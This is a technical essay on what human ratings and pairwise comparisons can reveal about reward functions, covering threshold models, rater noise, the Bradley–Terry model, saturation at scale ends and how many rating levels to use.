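Under a given model of the rater, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited ratings would determine it uniquely. This can be a stricter condition than reward learning needs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) requires only that infinite, exhaustive data be enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that whether the data are enough depends on what the reward will be used for. Several rewards may fit the data equally well, which does no harm if they all lead to the same decision.

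### Ratings without noise

Suppose a scale has two levels, "bad" and "good", with a cut point at 0, and three answers have qualities −1, 0.5 and 1. A rater without noise always calls the first answer bad and the other two good. Even from a million more ratings, we could not learn that the third answer is better than the second, or that the first lies 1 below the cut point rather than 10.

More levels make the intervals narrower but don't change the principle. In the noise-free case, *POLAR* (2022), a framework for teaching robots from human feedback, assigns probability 1 to the level whose two thresholds enclose the reward and 0 to every other level. If the developer knows the thresholds, each rating places the item's reward in a known interval. Otherwise, the ratings fix only the order between levels, so any item rated 4 is better than any item rated 3.

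### How noise shows the position within a level

Now suppose the same rater's perception has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. The rater then answers "good" with probability $\Phi(r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Quality | Rating without noise | Chance of "good" with noise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | bad | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | good | 0.69 |
| 1 | good | 0.84 |

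The last two answers no longer look the same. The closer an answer lies to the cut point, the more often the noise carries it across, so the share $p$ of "good" ratings measures the distance. Solving for quality gives

$$r = c + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A share of 0.69 gives a quality of 0.5, and a share of 0.84 gives a quality of 1. Unlimited independent ratings would determine the share exactly, and therefore the quality.

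Engineers who digitise signals have long used the same effect. A converter rounds each measurement to the nearest step, so they first add a small random signal, called dither, to make repeated measurements land on different steps. Rapp, Dawson and Goyal (2018) explain in *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* that without dither, if the natural noise is much smaller than a step, nearly all the rounded values are identical and their average is no better than a single one. On a five-level scale, a rater with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an item of quality 3.2 a 3 in 99.9% of cases, and the average stays at 3.00 however many ratings there are. With $\sigma = 0.65$, the average is 3.20.

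Rapp and colleagues found that adding dither helps only if the existing noise has a standard deviation below roughly a third of a step. Their rule applies only loosely to ratings, because it assumes dither of known size that is subtracted after rounding, and nobody can subtract a rater's noise. But the median rater's noise in the video-quality experiments was 0.65 levels, about twice that limit, so people using a five-level scale probably supply enough noise without added dither.

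### Which noise helps

Noise makes the ratings more informative only if it acts before the rater picks a level. Suppose a rater perceives quality perfectly but presses the wrong button one time in ten. Answers of quality 0.5 and 1 both get "good" in 90% of cases, so we learn no more from the ratings than we would without noise. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) treats noise before rounding as indispensable for recovery from single-bit data, and distinguishes it from errors that flip the bit afterwards.

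The noise also has to be independent across ratings. If a rater remembers the earlier verdict and repeats it, or a language model always returns its most probable answer, a hundred ratings of an item give no more information than one. Other raters can supply the missing variation. If many noise-free raters have cut points that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the shares of "good" ratings are again 0.16, 0.69 and 0.84. Differences in severity are useful here, although they cause problems when each rater sees different items.

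The developer also has to know the shape of the noise. *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) points out that anyone who relies on natural noise as dither cannot control it and must make assumptions about its distribution. A wrong assumption makes little difference in the middle of the scale but a large one near the ends. For example, a logistic curve scaled to resemble the normal one converts a share of 0.84 to a quality of 0.98 instead of the normal curve's 1.00, but converts a share of 0.9987 to 3.9 instead of 3.0.

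A developer can depend less on this assumption by asking raters whether an answer is better than a reference answer of known quality, drawn at random so that its quality is spread evenly between −3 and 3. A noise-free rater would prefer the answer of quality 0.5 to 58% of the references and the answer of quality 1 to 67%. Mean-zero noise of any shape leaves both percentages unchanged, as long as the answer's quality plus the noise stays between −3 and 3. The random reference acts as dither with a distribution the developer controls, but references of known quality are hard to find.

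### One rating per item

Most data sets for reward models contain only one or a few ratings per answer, too few to measure the share of "good" ratings for a single answer. A reward model can instead combine ratings from similar answers. If a thousand different answers all have a quality near 0.5 and each gets one rating, about 690 of the ratings will be "good". A model that treats the answers as similar can learn this share and convert it to a quality of 0.5.

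The mathematics of one-bit matrix completion shows that this can work. The task is to fill in a table of raters and items from an incomplete set of yes-or-no answers. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) assume that a few traits explain the whole table. Each rater and each item has one number per trait, and each entry is the result of multiplying the rater's number by the item's number for each trait and adding up the products. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 items and five traits, about 10,000 numbers account for a million entries, so each answer helps to estimate many others.

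Without noise, the underlying values can't be recovered, even with one trait and a complete table. If all the raters' and items' numbers are positive, every answer is "yes", and any other positive numbers would have produced the same table. Davenport and colleagues prove that if suitable noise is added before the answers are reduced to yes or no, the values can be recovered, even from a single answer per entry. Their bound on the error improves as the noise level $\sigma$ grows, as long as $\sigma$ is below the largest underlying value.

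Treating ratings as thresholded can matter more than keeping their detail. On a data set of film ratings from 1 to 5, Davenport and colleagues reduced every rating to a single bit and still predicted significantly better than a standard method that used all five levels. The two methods also used different models, so this result is not evidence that two levels are better than five.

Pooling ratings also requires noise to reveal finer differences in reward. If a consistent rater labels every answer above the cut point "good", all the answers with rewards near 0.5 get the same label, and so do all those with rewards near 1. A reward model trained on these labels may still return graded scores, but the gradation comes from how the model interpolates.

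Pooling also gives wrong estimates when the model treats unlike items as similar. Suppose half of a group of answers have quality 3 and half have −0.5, because half contain an error that the reward model can't detect. The share of "good" ratings is 0.65, which converts to a quality of 0.39, but the group's average quality is 1.25. The formula for $\sigma = 1$ no longer applies because the model has treated a real difference between answers as rater noise.

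### Unknown cut points and unequal noise

So far we have assumed that the cut point and $\sigma$ are known. Usually they aren't, and then the ratings can't determine the scale or zero point of the qualities. Multiplying every quality, every cut point and $\sigma$ by the same positive factor, or adding one constant to all qualities and cut points, leaves each $(c_k - r)/\sigma$ unchanged. The example fits equally well with a cut point of 10, a $\sigma$ of 2 and qualities of 8, 11 and 12. The ratios between gaps in quality stay the same, so in both versions the first gap is three times the second.

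This is often good enough. Developers tune the weight of the drift penalty anyway, which absorbs a change of scale, and they can set the first cut point to 0 and $\sigma$ to 1.

If people disagree more about some items than about others, even the order of the items can be lost. On the good/bad scale, an item with quality 1 and $\sigma = 1$ gets "good" in 84% of cases, while a better item with quality 2 and $\sigma = 4$ gets it in only 69%.

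A third level solves this problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two known cut points $c_1 < c_2$ determine both the quality and the noise of every item. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that the perceived quality exceeds each cut point, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(p_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = c_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

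With cut points at 0 and 1, an item that passes the first in 84% of ratings and the second in 50% has quality 1 and noise 1. If it passed the first in 98% of ratings instead, its quality would still be 1, but its noise would be 0.5. A three-level scale gives only these two shares per item, which are just enough to solve for quality and noise, so it can't test whether the noise is normally distributed. A five-level scale can, because it gives four shares per item.

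Fang and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation. For their experiments on real preference data, they took a score for each answer from an existing reward model or from judgements on several criteria, then cut the scores at two quantiles to make three-level labels, instead of having people rate single answers. A label made from one fixed score has none of the variation between raters that the proof relies on, so the reported gains don't show that people's ratings would identify the noise.

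### Distorted perception and differing viewpoints

Raters may also perceive quality nonlinearly. If they perceive $g(r)$ plus noise, where $r$ is the reward and $g$ is an unknown increasing function, ratings can determine $g(r)$ up to shift and scale. They can determine only the order of the values of $r$, because any other increasing function would fit equally well with different values of $r$. The distances in a fitted threshold model are therefore distances in perceived quality, and treating them as distances in reward requires the extra assumption that $g$ is linear.

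Not even the order is safe when the raters' viewpoints affect the ratings. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves that no method working on ratings alone can then guarantee the correct order of two items that differ in viewpoint. Its result can be reproduced with a simple model in which a rating equals the item's quality plus the product of the rater's and the item's positions on some political axis. Two raters stand at −1 and 1. A neutral answer has quality 2, and a partisan answer at position 1 has quality 1.5:

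| | Neutral answer | Partisan answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater at −1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rater at 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If the raters are instead at −2 and 0 and the partisan answer has quality 2.5, all four ratings stay the same, but the partisan answer is now the better one. The ratings show how far apart the raters are, but not who is neutral. A developer has to decide that, for instance by declaring the average rater neutral.

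### The ends of the scale

On the good/bad scale, an answer of quality 3 is rated "bad" about once in 740 ratings, and an answer of quality 4 about once in 31,600. Unlimited data would separate them, but with a few hundred ratings both would probably be rated "good" every time. This saturation occurs because the noise almost never changes the level of an answer far from every cut point. If the noise has a maximum size, say 2, both answers are always rated "good" and no amount of data can tell them apart.

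Adding rating levels helps only between the outermost cut points. The guarantees for dither in signal processing have the same limit, and *Task-Based Analog-to-Digital Converters* (2020) states them for inputs that never exceed the converter's range.

Saturation is a particular risk when the items improve during data collection. If a developer writes the level descriptions for an early chatbot and keeps them for its successors, more and more answers reach the top level, and the ratings capture fewer of the differences in quality that further training would need.

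### Mean rating and mean quality

Like the squared ratings in the earlier example of two chatbots, the good/bad scale can put averages in the wrong order. Suppose the cut point is 0 and $\sigma = 1$, and a developer is comparing two policies (rules by which a system chooses its behaviour) to find the one with the higher average quality. One always produces answers of quality 1. The other produces answers of quality 3 half the time and −0.5 the other half.

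| | Mean quality | Mean rating (good = 1, bad = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Half 3, half −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

The mean rating ranks all three kinds of answer correctly, at 0.999, 0.84 and 0.31, but favours the wrong policy. Raising the quality from 1 to 3 adds only 0.16 to the rating, because the scale is nearly saturated there. Lowering it from 1 to −0.5 is a smaller change in quality but reduces the rating by 0.53. Reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to these mean ratings would therefore favour the steady policy.

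If the cut point marks a real requirement, the steady policy may be the right choice, because a developer who needs as many acceptable answers as possible should maximise the share of answers rated "good".

Someone who does want mean quality has to convert each answer's share before averaging. Shares of 0.9987 and 0.3085 convert to 3 and −0.5, which average 1.25. Averaging the shares first gives the policy's overall share of 0.65, which converts to 0.39, as in the failed pooling above.

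The correction is fragile, though, because it depends on ratings at the saturated end of the scale. With normal noise, the mixed policy wins only if its good answers have a quality above 2.5, where about one rating in 160 is "bad". Suppose 99.2% of the ratings for these answers are "good". Their quality is then 2.41 and the mixed policy averages 0.95, so the steady one wins. With logistic noise, the same shares give the mixed policy 2.01 logits and the steady one 1.67, so the mixed policy wins. The winner can therefore depend on an assumption about noise that only very rare ratings could test.

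Economists have the same problem with surveys in which people call themselves "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the standard threshold models cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless both have exactly the same variance. If both groups have normal distributions with equal variance, the group with the higher mean is happier at every percentile, and stretching the scale cannot change that. If the variances differ, neither group is happier at every percentile, and some stretching of the scale reverses the order of the means. For example, a group with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a higher mean than one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1, but if true happiness is the exponential of the fitted value, the means are 3.1 and 3.7, and the second group is happier on average.

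Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal requires a factor to have different effects in different parts of the distribution. This suggests checking whether one chatbot gets a larger share of ratings than another at or above every level. If it does, changing the values of the levels while keeping their order cannot reverse the order of the mean ratings. If it instead gets more of both the highest and the lowest ratings, as the mixed policy does on a finer scale, the result depends on the value of each level.

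Choices between gambles would supply the missing information. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles over complete runs of behaviour determine the runs' total rewards, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. For example, a person could choose between a chatbot that always gives middling answers and one whose answers are equally likely to be excellent or poor. The result assumes that people choose the gamble with the higher average reward, but someone who dislikes risk might choose the steady chatbot even if its average reward were lower.

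### What comparisons identify

Noise-free comparisons rank all three answers in the first example, including the two that noise-free ratings could not separate, but they do not show how much the rewards differ.

With the right kind of noise, comparisons reveal the size of the reward gap between two items as well as their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 62% preference for one item means its reward is 0.5 higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that such noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noise-free ones do, but stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. If raters picked the worse item in 10% of cases regardless of the gap, the comparisons would reveal only the order, as they do without noise.

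Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the rewards up to an additive constant, provided that they link the items. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the graph of comparisons be strongly connected. This means that no group of items wins every comparison with the rest. Answers to different prompts are never compared, so a reward model must relate them through shared features, and its scores are meaningful only for items or features connected by similar comparisons.

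The constant is undetermined only because people compare items with each other. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty stretch of behaviour, whose reward is 0. The probability of preferring a clip with total reward $G$ to the empty stretch is $1/(1+e^{-\beta G})$, where $\beta$ is a known number that measures how consistently the rater chooses. This is also the formula for a good/bad rating with a cut point at 0 and logistic noise. With these added comparisons, the data determine every reward that can occur, including the zero point.

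In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a more pessimistic result, that no algorithm given only which answer a person prefers can always select the best language model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, but is worse than a rival by 0.2 on each of two other prompts, so the rival wins two of the three comparisons. Their theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, because it treats each preference as fixed, without noise whose frequency could reveal how much better one answer is than another.

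Whitfill and Slocum doubt that frequencies would help in practice. People would almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both gaps would look equally large. This is another case of saturation, combined with noise that differs between pairs, since people rarely hesitate over an obvious typo. They also object that most data sets contain only one comparison per pair, so the frequency can't be observed. That objection is weaker, because a reward model can pool similar pairs just as it pools similar items.

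### When the Bradley–Terry model fails

The logistic curve is an assumption, and Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them. His methods leave the curve unspecified and learn the policy without first identifying a reward.

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, ordinary training finds the version of it closest to the true preference probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it, so the learned reward depends on how the data were collected. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time. No Bradley–Terry model fits this, because the first two figures imply 94% for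 the third. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward gap between A and C is 1.94. It approaches 2.77 if they hardly ever compare A with C, and falls to 1.47 if they compare A with C ten times as often as each other pair.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, even the order of the items can depend on how often each pair was compared. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which item ranks first depends on which pair was compared least often. A flexible reward model trained on ratings with squared error avoids this problem because it learns each item's mean rating, which doesn't depend on how often people rated the other items.

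*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) removes the dependence for comparisons by estimating the log-odds of each pair, then fitting scores by least squares, weighting every pair equally. In the 80% example, this gives a gap of 1.85 between A and C. The scores still don't reproduce the preferences, but another team with a different mix of pairs would get the same scores.

A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure quality, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. If a developer labels everything from a strong chatbot as preferred and everything from a weak one as rejected, the reward model can fit perfectly while measuring only which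 chatbot probably wrote the answer.

Inattention also makes it harder to infer the reward gap from ratings. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap times the rater's attention, plus a default tendency to choose one of the answers. A preference of 73%, which is a log-odds of 1, could come from a gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 2 with half the attention, or no gap and a habit of choosing the longer answer. More comparisons of the same kind, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior cannot separate these explanations. Randomising the order of the answers would expose a habit of choosing the first one, but not a habit of choosing the longer one, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

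## Choosing the number of rating levels

More levels make each rating more precise, but with diminishing returns, because the rater's own noise remains however fine the scale is. We can use the threshold model to calculate how much precision an extra level adds if the rater stays equally consistent. Experiments are needed to test whether people do stay as consistent on a finer scale.

### The information in one rating

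Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate a quantity from one observation. Its inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. For a rating with $K$ levels, where level $k$ has probability $p_k$, it is

$$I(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{p_k}\left(\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial r}\right)^2 .$$

A level contributes a lot if its probability changes quickly with quality, and nothing if its probability stays the same. Putting in the threshold model with normal noise, and writing $a_k = (c_k - r)/\sigma$ for the distance from the item to each cut point, we get

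$$I(r) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big[\varphi(a_{k-1}) - \varphi(a_k)\big]^2}{\Phi(a_k) - \Phi(a_{k-1})},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. A rater who could report the perceived quality exactly, without rounding it to a level, would supply information of $1/\sigma^2$. The sum is therefore the share of the information that survives the rounding.

With two levels and one cut point, the share is $\varphi(a)^2 / [\Phi(a)(1-\Phi(a))]$. For an item exactly at the cut point this is $0.399^2/0.25$, or 64%, so eleven good/bad ratings are about as informative as seven unrounded ones. The share falls to 44% for an item 1σ from the cut point, 13% at 2σ and 1.5% at 3σ. At 3σ, it takes 69 good/bad ratings to match one unrounded rating.

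### What more levels add

More levels mean more cut points, so fewer items lie far from all of them. How much this helps depends on how far apart the items are compared with the noise. The table gives the average share when the best item is 4σ better than the worst and when it is 8σ better.

| Levels | Quality spread over 4σ | Quality spread over 8σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 64% | 43% |
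| 5 | 80% | 69% |
| 7 | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% |
| No limit | 95% | 97% |

*Own calculation. Average share of an unrounded rating's information, for items spread evenly over the range. The levels divide the range into equal parts, and the lowest and highest levels also take in everything beyond it.*

Even unlimited levels don't reach 100%, because a rater who perceives a quality beyond the end of the scale can only choose the end. All the figures are upper limits, since they assume the developer knows the cut points and σ and makes full use of them.

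The median rater in the video-quality experiments had noise of σ = 0.65 levels, so a five-level scale spans 7.7σ. The right-hand column therefore applies if the items fill the scale. Five levels are rather coarse for such a rater, and seven would add about 16% more information if the noise stayed the same.

The gains fade once a step between levels is smaller than σ. Rounding to steps of width $h$ adds an error that is spread almost evenly over the step and has a variance of about $h^2/12$. The rater's noise already has a variance of $\sigma^2$, so away from the ends of the scale the share of information kept is about

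$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + h^2/12}.$$

Rating steps of 2σ keep 75% of the information, and steps of 1σ keep 92%. Steps of σ/2 keep 98%, so finer steps can add only about 2% more.

Suppose a developer whose items are spread over 4σ considers going from five levels to ten, which shortens the steps from 0.8σ to 0.4σ. According to the table, the average gain in information is 12%, mostly because the outermost cut points move closer to the best and worst items. The formula gives a gain of only 4%, raising the share from 95% to 99%, because it ignores the ends of the scale, and no item is far from an end when the range is only 4σ. Because information is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, a 5% to 6% rise in the rater's noise would cancel the 12% gain, and a 2% rise would cancel the 4% gain.

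Asking a second rater to judge each item doubles the information. Going from two levels to five nearly doubles it and costs much less. Beyond five or seven levels, a developer usually gains more by collecting extra ratings than by adding levels.

### Do finer scales make people noisier?

A finer scale is worse only if it increases the rater's noise as a share of the whole scale. This can happen if the levels no longer have clear descriptions, or if the rater tires and starts picking round numbers. A rater will probably also hesitate between scores like 63 and 64 out of 100, because the difference means nothing to them. If this only shifts the answer by a point or two, it does no harm, because the rater's existing noise is much larger.

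Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated both cases with the threshold model. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the cut points divided the range from −2 to 2 into equal parts. They measured accuracy by how well the ratings reproduced the true order. When the noise didn't depend on the number of levels, accuracy improved quickly up to about four to six levels and flattened out between five and ten. Using more levels, up to 100, didn't reduce accuracy.

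Sun and colleagues then let the noise grow in proportion to the number of levels, and performance peaked at an intermediate number of levels instead of leveling off. With a noise of 0.05 for two levels and 0.5 for twenty, seven levels worked best. Doubling the noise at every number of levels reduced the best number to five, and quadrupling it reduced the best number to four. More noise should favor fewer levels, but the specific numbers follow from slopes that Sun and colleagues chose rather than measured. Under all three slopes, going from five levels to ten doubles the noise, which by itself removes three quarters of the information. I doubt that people's ratings get noisier that fast. But if the true values span only a few σ, a far smaller increase in noise would cancel the benefit of ten levels.

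Experiments with people give less clear results. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as the promptness of the service. Each person used eleven scales in random order, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings estimates their reliability, the share of the variance that comes from real differences.

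| Levels | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

These small differences in reliability correspond to larger relative differences in noise. The noise variance is 6.4% of the real variance at a reliability of 0.94 and 9.9% at 0.91, which is about one and a half times as much. The sample was too small to establish most of the differences between scales, but those with eight and nine levels were significantly more reliable than those with two, three, four or 101. The five-level scale did not differ significantly from any other.

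The drop at 101 levels is the best evidence here that a scale can be too fine, but the scale's different format could also explain it. On the 101-level scale, people wrote down a number instead of circling one from a printed row. The other measures showed no drop at 101 levels. For example, the ratings correlated with a separate overall score at 0.89 for both nine and 101 levels, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for two to four. That comparison may favour the 101-level scale, since the overall score was itself a number from 0 to 100.

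These reliabilities are also hard to apply to reward models because each person rated only one shop or restaurant. Someone who is lenient both times looks reliable, so the experiment counts the rater's constant shift as real variance. To measure how well a scale separates two answers, a developer needs an experiment in which the same people rate many items.

The respondents also rated the scales themselves. They found two, three and four levels quickest to use, but gave two levels only 18 points out of 100 for letting them express their feelings adequately. Five levels got 64, ten got 76 and 101 got 79. They rated the 101-level scale slowest and hardest to use. Time matters with paid raters, because a scale that adds 5% more information per item but takes 10% longer yields less information per hour.

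Later work has not settled how many levels are best. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) recommended between four and seven levels, but no more than respondents can tell apart, and saw little to gain from seven onwards. Sun and colleagues note that its data were simulated, and describe two recent experiments with opposite results. In 2019, Simms and colleagues found that a personality questionnaire worked less well with a continuous line than with six options. In 2024, Haslbeck and colleagues asked people about their feelings six times a day for two weeks, randomly assigning each person to seven levels or a continuous line. Answers on the line correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

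The studies agree most about short scales, finding that two or three levels usually lose a noticeable amount of information about the reward. Results for more than about seven levels differ from study to study. This pattern is consistent with rating noise that grows slowly with the number of levels, at a rate that depends on the questions and the raters.

### Where the cut points lie

Dividing a range into unequal levels can work better than dividing it equally. In the 4σ case, five equal levels have cut points 0.4σ and 1.2σ on either side of the middle, so the best and worst items are 0.8σ beyond the nearest cut point. Moving the cut points out to 0.6σ and 1.8σ raises the average share from 80% to 85%, about as much as adding two levels.

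Bad placement loses far more information than this gains. Suppose a developer keeps a scale written for an early chatbot, and later versions' answers are all better by 2σ. Half of the new answers lie above the old range. By the same calculation, the five equal levels keep 51% of the information instead of 80%. Ten levels keep 61%, still less than the 64% that three well-placed levels keep.

In practice, the descriptions of the levels determine the cut points. If the top level is described as "correct and helpful", most answers from a strong model will get that rating, and adding more levels between "useless" and "partly helpful" won't change that. To distinguish between those answers, the developer has to split the top level, perhaps by asking whether an expert would still want to change something.

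The best placement of the cut points also depends on the purpose. Filtering depends only on whether an item meets the required standard, so the cut points should lie close to that standard.

Kharyal and colleagues move the cut points during training. A robot that has just started to learn behaves badly nearly all the time, so their simulated rater starts with many narrow levels for bad behaviour and later merges them. For a simulated walker whose true score runs from 0 to 1,000, the rater starts with 16 levels, eight of them below 100. After 40 ratings, it switches to ten levels, three of them below 100.

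This fits the calculation above, but they did not test changing the levels separately from the rest of their method. Their simulated rater also knew the true score. Human raters would have to work out the new boundaries from a description, and might shift the other boundaries at the same time. Merging levels is easier than splitting them, because the developer can relabel the old ratings. After a split, the developer can't tell from the old ratings which side of the new cut point each item belongs on.

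### Tests on robot tasks

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the number of levels with simulated ratings on two robots. The simulated rater divided the largest possible range of reward for a clip into equal parts and reported, without noise, which part the clip's true reward fell into. Averaged over ten runs, adding levels improved learning for a two-legged walker trained with 1,000 ratings but worsened it for a four-legged robot trained with 2,000. Five or six levels did better than a method trained on pairwise comparisons on the walker, as did two or three on the four-legged robot.

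White and colleagues suspect that their choice of cut points caused the decline, but I think this can't be the whole explanation. When the levels are equal parts of the same range, merging neighbouring levels of a six-level scale in pairs gives exactly the ratings of a three-level scale. Since the ratings had no noise, the finer ones could not have been less informative about the same clips. The loss must have come from how the learning method used them, including which clips it then chose to have rated. One possible reason is that some levels contained very few clips, which White and colleagues mention as a limitation of their method.

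White and colleagues also ran a test with a human rater, an expert who was one of the authors. The expert rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels, and the team trained the robot three times for each scale. The robot learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. The team concludes that too many levels make a person's ratings inconsistent, because it becomes hard to give each level a meaning.

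That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It used one rater and three runs per scale, and did not measure how consistent the ratings were. The decline at eight levels could equally have come from the method itself, which had also had trouble with many levels on the four-legged robot, where the rater made no errors. Their larger study, with 20 participants, used only two levels, so it can't show which explanation is right.

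The best number of levels may depend on the training method, even with the same raters. Kharyal and colleagues tested White and colleagues' method and their own with different numbers of levels, using simulated ratings of a robot arm reaching for a target. The results of the older method depended strongly on the number of levels, while those of the new one hardly changed. The older method pulls the predicted rewards of all clips in a level towards the same value, whereas the new one uses only the order of the levels.

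They also let eight participants choose how many levels to use when rating clips of the arm, of a one-legged hopping robot or of both. Participants could add a level if a clip was better or worse than any they had seen before. The participants used between 4 and 12 levels, with an average of 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper.

So people who can choose freely pick more than two or three levels, which agrees with what Preston and Colman's respondents said about expressing themselves. This doesn't show that their ratings were most accurate with the number they chose. Some participants put only one clip into one of their levels, and a level like that adds almost no information. When each person has their own scale, one person's 5 may be the top and another's the middle, so a developer has to fit separate cut points for each rater or use only the order of each person's ratings.

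### Scales for language-model judges

Developers who use a language model as a rater also have to choose its scale, and a coarser one has sometimes done better. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained a language model to check solutions to programming problems. The model read a correct and an incorrect solution, scored each, and succeeded if the correct one got the higher score. *CoRPO* compares two scales. One had four values: −2 ("very confident" incorrect), −1 ("likely" incorrect), 1 ("likely" correct) and 2 ("very confident" correct). The other, described as a 10-point scale, had the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

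| | Four values | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, average success over 16 attempts | 56% | 37% |
| Programming, at least one success in 16 attempts | 83% | 85% |
| Mathematics, average success over 16 attempts | 53% | 50% |
| Mathematics, at least one success in 16 attempts | 82% | 82% |

The coarse scale made the model much more consistent at judging programs, the task it was trained on, but didn't increase the number of problems the model could judge correctly at least once. On mathematics, which it wasn't trained on, the scales gave nearly equal results. The programming test had 196 problems, so the difference between 83% and 85% is about four problems.

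This result does not show that people should use four levels. Garg and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the difference between its two scores, so changing the scale changed what the model learned. They think the small partial rewards of the finer scale gave it too weak a signal. Human raters are not trained on the scale in this way. The model also saw both solutions at once, so its scores were not strictly absolute ratings. The scales also differed in more than their number of values, because 0 to 10 has a middle value and the four-value scale forces the model to decide between correct and incorrect.

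*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scores from people and language models on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, and the models scored the same items. Each student used all three scales, in random order. The models agreed best with the students on the 0–5 scale. However, raters could give fractions on every scale, so 3.4 out of 5 was as valid as 68 out of 100. By design, the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not the number of levels. The result supports using a 0–5 range for a model judge whose scores should match people's, but it doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven.

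Choosing among many levels may tire a person but not a model. A model that always returns its most probable answer also lacks the noise that would reveal an item's position within a level. Finer levels may therefore be more useful with such a model, provided it uses them, which the models in the hate-speech study did not always do.

### A pilot for choosing the scale

A small pilot can rule out bad choices, though neither the calculation nor the experiments give a number that is right for every task. Seven levels, each with a written description, is a reasonable start. Starting with slightly too many is better than starting with too few, because merging levels later is easy and splitting them requires new ratings.

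The pilot items should cover the whole range of quality the developer expects, including answers as good as those the system may give at the end of training. Four people can rate 60 such items, then rate them again about a week later in a new random order, which gives 240 pairs of ratings. The delay matters because people who remember their first rating will repeat it and look more consistent than they are.

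The difference between a person's two ratings of an item contains no constant shift, only noise and rounding. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s_d$ levels, then

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{s_d^2}{2} - \frac{1}{12},$$

where the last term removes the rounding error. Suppose $s_d$ is 1.2. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.64 and σ is 0.8 levels, so one step equals 1.25σ. The formula needs items away from the ends of the scale, where clipping makes people look more consistent than they are, and it becomes unreliable if σ is less than about half a level. In that case, most of the second ratings will match the first, which is already a sign that the steps are large compared with the noise.

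With steps of 1.25σ, the scale keeps about 88% of the information for items away from the ends, and there is little reason to change it. If the steps are wider than 2σ, the scale loses a quarter of the information or more, and splitting levels is worthwhile if the raters can describe what would separate the new levels. If the steps are narrower than σ/2, merging neighbouring levels in pairs loses at most about 6% of the information and may save time.

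The developer should next count how often the raters used each level. If a third of the items are in the top level, the developer should split that level before adding any others. A level that hardly anyone uses can be merged with a neighbour, unless it is reserved for something rare and important, such as dangerous advice. If the steps between levels come out in the wrong order in a Rasch model, that is another reason to merge levels, or at least to rewrite their descriptions.

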